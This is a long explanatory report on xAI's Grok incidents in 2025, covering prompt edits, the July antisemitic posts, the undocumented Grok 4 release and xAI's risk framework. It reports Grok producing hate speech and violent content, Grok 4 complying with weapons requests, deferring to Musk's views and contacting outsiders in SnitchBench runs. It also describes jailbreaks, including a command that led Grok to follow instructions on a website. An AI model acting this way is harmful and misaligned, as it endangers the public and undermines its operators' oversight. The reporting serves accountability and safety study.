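xAI does not appear to have named the person responsible. It also left out the wording of the edit and what its investigation had found. Engadget noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* that it didn't explain how someone without authority had such access, or why the change at first went unnoticed. In February, Babuschkin had at least described the employee's motive and denied that Musk was involved. The May statement contained no such denial.

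Many people suspected that Musk was behind the edit. He grew up in South Africa and has often promoted claims about the persecution of white farmers there. On 13 May he shared a video of a road lined with white crosses and wrote, "So many crosses." The original post said each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. The edit followed that night. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* describes this sequence and a precedent from 2023, when Musk demanded changes to Twitter's algorithm after a post by President Biden drew a larger audience than his own.

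The time of the change doesn't rule out Musk, because he was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, and 3:15 AM in California was early afternoon in Qatar. But it is only weak evidence that he was responsible, since plenty of engineers work at night.

None of this is direct evidence, and Gizmodo acknowledges that it has no proof. It suggests that employees may have seen Grok contradict Musk and tried to make its answers more favourable to him, which would closely resemble Babuschkin's account of February. VentureBeat also mentions a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment as possibilities. The subject would have suited an employee who wanted to make Musk look ridiculous.

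When a journalist asked the Grok account whether Musk was the rogue employee, it replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The reply is worthless as evidence, but the argument has some merit, because Musk could have ordered the change openly, and it would be odd to call an order from the owner unauthorised. But an engineer who received such an order in the middle of the night may well have skipped the review, which would have given xAI good reason to call the change unauthorised. To outsiders, an order from Musk would look the same as an employee's attempt to please him, and xAI has not released the records that might distinguish the two.

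## July 2025: Grok's antisemitic posts and xAI's explanation

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, and by July 2025 it had been doing so for less than two months. For hours on 8 July, the Grok account on X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI later blamed a set of instructions that outsiders could not find in the published prompts.

### From 4 July to 8 July

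Musk was already dissatisfied with Grok's politics when, in June, Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR notes is true. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that he also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

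On Friday, 4 July, Musk announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly." He said users should notice a difference but didn't say what xAI had changed. The Daily Dot traces strange replies to the next day. Swindle, in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, reported that Grok's replies that weekend included a common antisemitic trope. The AI commentator TheZvi, in *No, Grok, No*, quotes an exchange from the days before the worst posts, in which Grok linked "subversive" themes in films to Jewish studio executives.

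xAI also edited the published prompt that weekend. It added an instruction to treat "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media" as biased, and another not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that the previous version had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream sources.

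The worst posts came on Tuesday, 8 July. Floods in Texas had just killed more than a hundred people, including dozens of children at a Christian camp, and an X account under the name "Cindy Steinberg" had celebrated the deaths. The account was probably a fake made to provoke anger. Grok condemned the account and then remarked on the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase. When users asked what that meant, Grok wrote that the name was Jewish and added a string of stereotypes about Jews. Someone asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler.

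In other replies Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Jewish Insider, an American news site, reports that Grok also described raping an X user and suggested ways to break into his house.

Many people were trying to get antisemitic replies from Grok. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading it, and TheZvi concedes that the famous examples are cherry-picked and that a screenshot can leave out instructions hidden in a user's message. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* mentions observers who found antisemitic comments in threads where nobody had obviously asked for them.

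### Removal and reactions

xAI disabled the account's replies on Tuesday afternoon. For a time Grok produced only images, and then it stopped producing those too. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes the statement that the account posted that evening: xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The wording suggests that xAI previously had no effective filter for hate speech on Grok's public replies.

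Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, which had also insulted the country's president. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that opposes antisemitism and had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the new version "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Linda Yaccarino resigned as X's chief executive on Wednesday without mentioning the posts. Her departure was reportedly months in the making, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Musk said the same day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". xAI launched Grok 4 that night.

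Later that week, a group in Congress led by two Democrats and a Republican wrote to Musk to ask why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data and weights. A bipartisan task force later asked xAI what tests it ran before updating Grok, whether any of them checked for antisemitism, and whether it planned a "conspiracy" version in which such comments would count as a feature (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

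Within days of the posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract to use a version of Grok. Jewish Democrats in the House asked the defence secretary whether Musk could alter that version on his own.

### xAI's account

The Grok account apologised for its "horrific behavior" late on Friday 11 July (12 July in Europe). A technical explanation followed in the same thread. The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the explanation.

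xAI blamed an update to an "upstream code path", meaning software that prepares text before it reaches the model. The update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and added "deprecated" instructions, which xAI had retired but not deleted, to the text Grok received with each request. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled Grok's account at about 3:13 PM. The update had been active for 16 hours, although xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May.

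The appended text had about a dozen instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. To find the ones responsible, xAI ran ablations, in which engineers remove parts of the input and check whether the behaviour goes away. It blamed three instructions:

- to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending "people who are politically correct"
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response"
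- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

xAI said that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, "including any hate speech". It deleted the instructions, rebuilt the system and replayed the threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone. It also promised more checks before release.

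xAI did not claim this time that an employee had acted without permission. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, write that it blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July posts, but that was its explanation for May. In August Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told the members of Congress that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the incident had involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

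### How copying a thread's tone makes it worse

The mechanism xAI describes is plausible, because Grok receives the surrounding conversation along with the question. Suppose someone posts an insult about Jews and another user tags Grok to ask whether it is true. An instruction to reflect the tone of the post makes a hostile reply more likely, and that reply becomes part of the thread. Users who enjoy it have a reason to tag Grok again, and the model then receives both the insult and its own earlier agreement, so the tone it is supposed to match is harsher than before.

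*Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 requests to Grok on X and the replies to them, found that users made 79.8% of the requests inside existing conversations.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *@GrokSet*. They collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three people then read every flagged reply to see what had led to it. The two main patterns were users asking Grok to play a character and Grok picking up a user's aggressive slang. In one case, a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water, and Grok gave a correct explanation full of profanity.

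The study shows that Grok copied hostile language, but it can't show how much this contributed to Grok's posts on 8 July. The detector flagged no threats or identity attacks in the seven months studied, which include that day. Either the worst posts had disappeared before the researchers collected their data, or the detector missed them. Migliarini and colleagues warn about deleted posts and treat their rate as a lower bound.

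One flagged reply, full of insults about a deleted Pentagon web page, dates from March, so Grok could already be abusive months before the update that xAI blamed.

### Problems with the account

The dates are hard to reconcile with xAI's explanation. The update xAI blamed went live late on Monday, but people had reported antisemitic replies over the weekend, so something else must have contributed to those earlier replies, perhaps the weekend's prompt edit or whatever Musk was announcing on 4 July. xAI discusses neither in its thread. The retired instructions could still explain why the replies were so much worse on Tuesday.

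The word "deprecated" implies that xAI had used these instructions before. At least some of them were close to text that had been live. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported in May that the published prompt described Grok as "extremely skeptical", and the appended text did too. If Grok had previously run with all of the instructions without praising Hitler, they were not enough on their own to cause the posts. They may have interacted badly with the newer prompt, or the model may have changed in the meantime. xAI did not say when it had last used the instructions.

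Copying also can't explain an antisemitic reply in a thread with no antisemitism. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. The appended text required Grok to mention any news or "backstory" related to a post, which might have brought up subjects that nobody had raised. Hidden text in the users' messages is another possible explanation.

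The trouble was confined to Grok's public X account, which is a point in xAI's favour. The private version behaved normally in all the reports TheZvi had seen. If both versions used the same model, a fault in training should have shown up in both, at least to some degree. The difference suggests that something specific to the X account was needed to produce the posts, though it doesn't show that this was enough on its own.

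Musk's comments fit poorly with xAI's thread, which called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". On 12 July he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes him saying that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts can be literally true, since a bad instruction may have drawn out something already in the model. In that case, Lim was right that nobody had altered the model for this update, but she did not settle the lawmakers' question about what Grok had learned in training.

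### The prompts that outsiders could read

Before xAI explained the posts, people looked for the cause on GitHub. On 10 July, the programmer Simon Willison guessed in *Grok 4* (2025) that the lines there about biased media and politically incorrect claims were "the root of the problem". He added a correction two days later because xAI had blamed different lines, which it had never published.

| Date in July | Change to Grok's instructions on X | Visible on GitHub? |
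|---|---|---|
| 6 | xAI adds the lines on biased media and "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| 7 (11 PM Pacific) | The update appends the retired instructions | No |
| 8 or 9 | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 12 | xAI adds a similar line, permitting "politically incorrect" replies | Yes |
| 15 | xAI deletes a line against repeating "the crap from context" and adds one requiring "independent analysis" | Yes |

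The later dates come from Neumann and colleagues, who traced the edits in the public record. NPR reported that the first deletion happened on Tuesday, 8 July, but it is dated 9 July in the public record, perhaps because of time zones.

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line while the scandal was at its height, so it probably suspected that line too. It restored the permission within days, in slightly different words. This is what one would expect if its investigation had cleared the line, although a more cautious company might have waited longer. The deletion on 15 July is harder to understand. According to xAI, copying the context had caused the posts, and three days after saying so it removed an instruction that discouraged exactly that.

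Willison recommended that xAI update the public copies automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would help with forgotten updates, but it wouldn't have exposed the July fault if separate code later added the text that caused it. Outsiders would have needed the final text that the model received. xAI could publish samples of this text with private details removed. If xAI's account is correct, people who read the published prompts were looking at the wrong lines.

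### Would this happen to another model?

Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt. Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt can't make other companies' models produce Nazism and fantasies of rape. Willison added that if such a change did cause this behaviour in Grok, xAI must have taken "a much looser approach to model safety" than its competitors.

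TheZvi was "very confident" that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced similar posts. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, told Engadget (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*) that a change in training was a more likely cause than the prompt. He would have expected xAI to suppress hateful replies through training, or at least to run a separate program that detected them, and he considered one line in a prompt an unreliable safeguard.

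All of these critics were responding to the published prompt, since xAI had not yet named the other instructions, which are stronger. They describe Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of how others feel, and combine this with orders to be engaging and match the thread's tone. This weakens the critics' objection somewhat, but it doesn't explain why Grok's safety training didn't prevent the posts.

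Another reply is that a short prompt leaves most of a character undefined, and the model fills in the rest. The essay *Alignment fine-tuning is character writing* gives a harmless example, in which a model was asked to play a fictional woman from a 300-word description that mentioned she was half French. The model began talking about wine and cheese almost at once. A model trained on a great deal of internet text may likewise associate a "based" truth-teller who enjoys offending people with the far right. This could happen to any company's model, but strong safety training should limit how far the character goes.

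Prompts can also have a very large effect on other models under special conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned to study a Hitler persona. The models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time without a system prompt, 69% of the time with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", and 0% of the time when instructed to adopt an unexpected character. A few innocent words can increase or eliminate such behaviour, but only because training had put it there. The result supports Bicking's conclusion more than xAI's.

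Any explanation of how training might have caused this is speculative. One possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a model whose output, after training on insecure code, included the claim that AI should enslave humans. Training Grok on the provocative statements Musk collected in June might have had a similar effect, but there is no evidence that xAI did this before July. Messing also considered whether posts from X had made the training data more hateful, but said it was hard to tell without knowing what the data contained. Engadget points out that such a gradual change also wouldn't explain why Grok changed so much after a single update.

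The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that Grok's case was so unusual. He compares it with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, which agreed with users even when they were delusional. OpenAI had wanted a pleasant model and Musk a more right-wing one, and both models went further than intended. The comparison is fair but leaves out that companies had had years to learn about the particular danger Grok faced. In 2016, in almost the same kind of incident, users of Twitter, X's predecessor, got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler in less than a day.

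The most likely explanation combines the two causes, as Czopek also concluded at the time. The instructions on X seem to have triggered the posts, and weak safety training or filtering failed to stop them.

### Later tests on Grok

The New York Times tested how Grok's prompts affected its answers in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper's reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. The questions came from a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the subject of Musk's complaint in June. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt.

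By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). A business version without these prompts gave more neutral answers. The test is good evidence that xAI could change Grok's politics through the prompt alone, though not always in the direction it wanted. It did not cover antisemitism or the retired instructions.

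*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) presents a way to detect such changes from outside. The method asks a chatbot the same questions at two different times, repeating each question several times. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the averages. To rule out chance, it shuffles the two sets of answers together many times and checks how often a random split produces a difference as large. With Grok 4 and a real prompt from xAI, the method detected all 37 cases in which the instructions differed and raised no false alarm in the other 13. Someone running it hourly in July might have caught the unannounced update even though it did not appear on GitHub. The method can only show that answers have changed, so a person would still have had to read them to find out how.

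Grok still adapted its answers to its users a year later. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used simulated users who revealed their position on abortion and later asked about gun control. Grok was the only assistant whose answers on guns followed the user's position on abortion. This is a milder kind of mirroring than copying a thread's insults, and the audit could not determine whether xAI intended it. The audit also found that Grok's answers on abortion had changed considerably between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, again without visible cause.

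xAI blamed three lines of instructions for the posts. No published study appears to have tested those lines on the model xAI was using in July. Outsiders could have run a reasonable test, because xAI disclosed the text and the audit still had access to a version of Grok 3 in February 2026. They could have replayed the same threads with and without the three lines, then tried the lines on competitors' models to test Bicking's claim. xAI says it ran the first of these tests during its investigation, but its thread gives no figures.

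## July 2025: Grok 4 is released without a system card

xAI introduced Grok 4 in a livestream on the night of 9 July, the day after it had switched off the Grok account's replies on X. Musk and his team did not address the antisemitic posts during the broadcast, as VentureBeat noted. Paying users and developers got the model immediately. The system card came out on 20 August, 42 days later.

### Claims, checks and prices

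In its launch post, xAI called Grok 4 "the most intelligent model in the world". xAI had relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. This stage used more than ten times as much computing power as before. A second version, Grok 4 Heavy, makes several attempts at a problem in parallel and compares the results. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ as the AI Race Heats Up* reports that Heavy scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Google's Gemini, the best competitor, scored 26.9%.

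Outsiders confirmed some of this. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, ran Grok 4 on questions xAI had never seen and approved the results xAI showed at launch. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, put Grok 4 first on its overall index, with 73 points against 70 for the closest rivals. The model did less well in ordinary use. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a long review on the forum LessWrong, mentions a comparison based on about 6,000 real requests in which users ranked it 66th, below Grok 3. It concludes that Grok 4 was a decent model whose test scores made it look better than it was.

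The SuperGrok subscription cost $30 a month, and SuperGrok Heavy, the only plan with the Heavy version, cost $300. Developers paid $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. According to Willison, Anthropic charged the same for Claude Sonnet 4, which had come with a system card.

ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis both tested Grok 4 before the public could use it, so xAI was able to arrange outside tests of the model's intelligence on its own schedule. xAI published no outside safety tests, and its launch post contains no safety results.

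xAI was plainly in a hurry. Jimmy Ba, one of its founders, remarked at the launch that Grok 2 had been "only a concept" twelve months earlier. Fortune (2025) concluded that Musk had put speed ahead of safety in his eagerness to overtake OpenAI. But Musk also had his own idea of what safety required. He said in the livestream that the most important thing was for an AI "to be maximally truth-seeking", which is a goal for the model's character and doesn't tell anyone what to test before a release.

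### What buyers and researchers could not know

A business thinking of building on Grok 4 could read the benchmark scores, the prices and a list of certifications for security and the handling of personal data. The certifications did not cover whether the model refused dangerous requests, how often it lied, or how easily someone could hijack it with instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

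Some buyers learned how Grok 4 behaved from hobbyists. The programmer Theo Browne ran SnitchBench, which measures how often a model with access to email or similar tools reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. *Grok 4 Various Things* reports that Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 80%. The previous highest rates were 90% and 40%. The scenarios were artificial, and some encouraged the model to act boldly. Still, a company about to connect Grok 4 to its mail server would have wanted to know about this behaviour, and a system card is the natural place to disclose it.

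Willison noted that developers could not see Grok 4's reasoning or turn that reasoning off. When users reported odd answers from the Heavy version, Willison (2025) could not tell from outside how it had produced them. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training methods, training data and knowledge cutoff among the details xAI had not disclosed.

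What researchers knew about Grok 3 was also a poor guide to Grok 4, because xAI had changed its training recipe considerably. They couldn't compare the two models' safety because xAI had published no safety results for either. The lack of results was more awkward because xAI had said that Grok 4 surpassed nearly all graduate students in every discipline, which would include chemistry and virology.

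People outside xAI did not know whether to expect a system card for Grok 4. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reports asking the company whether one existed or would be released and getting no reply.

### Failing to test and failing to publish

In mid-July, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" in a thread on X, which TheZvi quotes at length in *AI #125*. Barak thought other problems were worse than MechaHitler. He said xAI had released no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training, since the model would give advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. He also criticised Grok's new "companion mode", in which subscribers talk to animated characters, for amplifying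 emotional dependence.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, similarly called it "reckless" that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing", according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. He wrote that other companies at least do something to assess safety before release and write down what they find, but that xAI does not.

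Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that it was "false" to say the company had run no "dangerous capability evals". He gave no results.

Marks had accused xAI of publishing nothing and testing nothing. Nobody denied the first accusation, but Hendrycks, who was in a position to know, disputed the second. He was probably right, since xAI's August card contained results from tests of this kind.

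Whether xAI skipped the tests or only the report matters because a company that hasn't tested its model doesn't know how dangerous it is, while one that has may already have acted on the results. Proper testing can take weeks of skilled work, but a short report on finished tests takes days. If Hendrycks was right that xAI ran tests, then pressure to catch up is a weaker explanation for the missing card than it would be for missing tests. xAI has given no reason for the omission. It may have disliked the results, or its managers may not have thought the release needed a report.

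Hendrycks's reply also didn't answer Barak's other complaint. A test for dangerous capabilities doesn't show that the safeguards would stop the model from helping an attacker, or that the developer trained it to refuse. Marks wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Outsiders couldn't begin to answer those questions until six weeks later.

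Both critics worked for companies that would gain if customers lost confidence in Grok. Barak wrote that he hadn't wanted to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition". He said he didn't want Grok to fail and that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers. He also pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all competitors of his employer, published at least a model card with some test results.

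Anyone could check Marks's main charge by looking for a system card, so it didn't depend on a rival's assurance of good faith, which isn't worth much on its own. Willison and VentureBeat, who had no competing product, had already pointed out that the card was missing, Willison on 10 July and VentureBeat in its launch report. Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google had their own problems with safety reporting, including cards that came out late.

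### One user's test of the safeguards

xAI had published no figures on Grok 4's safeguards, so some of the most detailed public evidence came from eleventhsavi0r, a pseudonymous newcomer to LessWrong. The user tested the model on 10 and 11 July and posted the results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025).

The user asked for help with chemical and nuclear weapons, a dangerous pathogen, illegal drugs, extremist propaganda and self-harm. The user deliberately avoided role play and long, gradually escalating conversations, which are the usual ways to get past a model's safeguards. The most elaborate tricks were a claim that the request was "for educational purposes" and an instruction to ignore extraneous instructions. Grok 4 complied in every category the post describes. In its visible reasoning, the model often labelled a request dangerous or illegal before complying,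 so it could evidently recognise many of these requests but did not reliably refuse them.

The post can show that the safeguards sometimes failed against very plain requests, but not how often. It gives one or two examples per category, with no count of refusals and no parallel test of other companies' models. The user did not check whether the instructions would work, and admitted that the nuclear answer was not very actionable. The user also did not test malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons. Readers had to trust the account of a stranger who had sensibly removed the details.

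Barak's remarks about chemical weapons and suicide methods are consistent with these reports, though he may have drawn on them. Grok's web searches created another weakness. Pliny, a pseudonymous user well known for breaking AI safeguards, got around Grok 4 Heavy's restrictions by opening a conversation with a short made-up command. *Grok 4 Various Things* suggests that Grok searched the web for the phrase, found Pliny's own site and followed what it read there. Users soon reported that xAI had blocked the method.

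xAI did respond to the wider problem. By 15 July, according to the LessWrong user, it had added simple filters that blocked some questions on chemistry, biology and self-harm, apparently by looking for keywords. They stopped none of the methods in the post. The user spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff the next day and saw no further improvement. If this account is accurate, xAI was still adding basic safeguards six days after it had started selling the model.

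One LessWrong commenter was not alarmed, arguing that refusals protect a company's brand but do almost nothing about the risk that a future AI escapes human control, which depends on how capable the system is. On this view, omitting refusals is no sign of negligence. Another replied that the omission shows how carefully a company works. A later comment added that xAI had since said it relied on safeguards, rather than the model's lack of knowledge, to prevent chemical and biological misuse. That weakens the first commenter's defence, since a company that relies on safeguards needs them to work.

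### Searching for Musk's opinion

Within two days of the launch, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Musk thought before it answered a contested question. The data scientist Jeremy Howard published a video in which he asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. A caption appeared saying that Grok was considering Musk's views, and Grok then answered "Israel".

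MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited were about Musk. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions* divides the 64 into 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, so most of the web pages must also have been about him.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports getting the same result on the first attempt. The app showed a summary of the model's reasoning and listed the searches it ran. One search was limited to posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches are better evidence than a chatbot's explanation of itself, because they are actions the system took and their results can be inspected.

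The behaviour depended on the subject and the wording. The Decoder found it when asking about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asking about mangoes. A report by the news agency AFP, which eNCA published as *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases.

| Question | What Grok consulted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who do you support, Israel or Palestine? One word (Howard, Willison) | Musk's posts and pages about his views | "Israel" |
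| The same question (another user) | Statements by Grok itself | "Palestine" |
| Who *should one* support? One word (Willison) | Three web searches and two on X | A long comparison of both sides |
| Who do you support for mayor of New York? (reported by AFP) | Polls, then Musk's posts | A discussion of one candidate that noted a possible conflict with "Elon's vision" |

Willison found no instruction from xAI behind the behaviour, though the February edit protecting Musk from criticism had made one the obvious explanation. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's views when asked for its own. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. The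 different result when the question said "one" instead of "you" fits his guess well, since that version doesn't ask for Grok's own opinion.

xAI gave the same explanation on 15 July. Asked "What do you think?", it wrote, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". The company admitted to a related fault. Grok 4 has no surname, and when users asked for one it searched the web and came back with "MechaHitler" from the jokes about the previous week's posts. To fix both, xAI changed the prompt and published the change. A new line told Grok to answer from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

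xAI deserves credit for fixing the problem quickly and openly. But the fix only changed the prompt, so developers who write their own prompts may not get the new line. As with the May edit, a routine set of test questions would probably have exposed the problem before users did.

The episode is ambiguous evidence about Musk's influence. Nobody has shown that he asked for Grok to defer to his politics, and the absence of any instruction to do so counts against the idea. But a model can defer to its owner's politics only if it has learned that they are relevant, and Musk may have helped teach Grok this by spending weeks publicly complaining about its answers and promising to change them.

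### The Pentagon contract

On 14 July, five days after the launch, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. The department may spend up to $200 million on each contract (CDAO, 2025). Axios also covered xAI's contract in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that xAI announced on the same day that it had set up a division for government customers and joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue from which federal agencies buy.

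The office described the companies as pioneers in addressing both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI, but it didn't mention safety reports. xAI got the same ceiling as three competitors that published such reports, although it had released nothing about the risks of its newest model. The omission doesn't seem to have hurt xAI with this customer.

The Pentagon contract is weak evidence of how much buyers cared about the missing system card. Officials must have settled most of the terms before Grok 4 came out, so its missing card can hardly have affected their decision, although Grok 3 had no safety report either. The department may also have seen test results in private. It was an unusual customer, too, because Musk had worked for the government until shortly before. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department whether officials had discussed the contract with him during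 that time. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025) cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere", when the department had been considering other companies for months. If Musk's connections won the contract, it reveals little about how much other buyers cared.

Private customers had more reason to hesitate. VentureBeat advised businesses to avoid Grok, mainly because Musk wanted it to reflect his own views. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at Wharton, wrote that there were already many very good models and that "you actually want to trust the model you are building on". It is unknown how many buyers stayed away for such reasons.

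## August to November 2025: the final framework and the first model cards

xAI published its final Risk Management Framework (RMF) on 20 August 2025, together with the model card for Grok 4. Outsiders could now compare a Grok model's safety results with limits in a finished policy. In the card for its next model, dated 26 August, xAI reported a result well above one of those limits.

### The final text beside the draft

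The final version keeps the draft's structure and much of its wording. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Draft, 10 February | Final text, 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only models not yet in development | xAI's models, "such as Grok" |
| Dangerous knowledge and skills | Six tests, with "X%" and example limits | Five of the six tests, with no limits |
| Answers on weapons topics | No limit | Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries |
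| Honesty | "X%", with below 50% as the example | MASK dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 |
| Power-seeking and corrigibility | Four measures with example limits | None of the four; a sycophancy test instead, with no limit |
| Attacks on the safeguards | Staff and qualified outsiders "will" carry them out | xAI evaluates robustness "continually", with no promise to use outsiders |
| Release decisions | Safeguards are adequate only if scores are within the limits | xAI will "balance various factors" |
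| Emergencies | xAI "would" act | xAI "may" act |

The draft and the August framework list the same four emergency steps, from notifying the police to holding a post-mortem. In August xAI wrote that it "may" take each of them, and that it may call the police if it decides this is "warranted". The draft had already described the steps as potential ones, so the practical difference is probably small, and lawyers dislike promises about emergencies nobody can foresee. But the shutdown step applies only once xAI has concluded that leaving a system on would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe, and it is hard to see why a company would then want the option of leaving it on.

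Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, considers the loss of the capability limits the biggest change. He concedes that xAI didn't need them for biology and chemistry, because it now claimed that its safeguards would keep people from getting at Grok's knowledge, rather than that Grok lacked it. That position is coherent, and more realistic for a general-purpose model than the draft's limit of "e.g. 15%" on virology. But it depends entirely on how well the safeguards withstand attack, and xAI had just dropped its promise to have outsiders attack them.

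xAI set no limit of either kind for hacking. It wrote that independent testers had found its models weaker than a human professional at realistic attacks, and that it therefore relied on Grok's general policy of refusing criminal requests. It did not say what score would make that policy insufficient. It judged the nuclear and radiological risk acceptable because governments guard the information and the materials. Stein-Perlman thinks the conclusion was probably right for Grok 4, but points out that the same reasoning would clear every future model too.

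In the draft, xAI intended to have adequate safeguards before "broad internal or external deployment". The final text also omits this commitment for internal deployment. This omission matters more for loss of control, because engineers may give a new model access to their company's code and computers well before any customer sees it. A risk that comes from the model itself can therefore begin during internal use.

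### Named bottlenecks and working filters

The best part of the new framework is its treatment of biological and chemical weapons. xAI broke the making of such a weapon into stages and named five points at which Grok should withhold detailed help:

- planning an attack with a pathogen or chemical weapon
- getting round the controls on restricted supplies and equipment
- acquiring or producing listed pathogens and chemicals
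- understanding what makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent
- carrying out laboratory methods specific to pathogens that infect animals

xAI calls these points bottlenecks. It identified them with SecureBio, the American standards agency NIST, the research organisation RAND and EBRC, a consortium for engineering biology. Grok's filters watch conversations for these topics.

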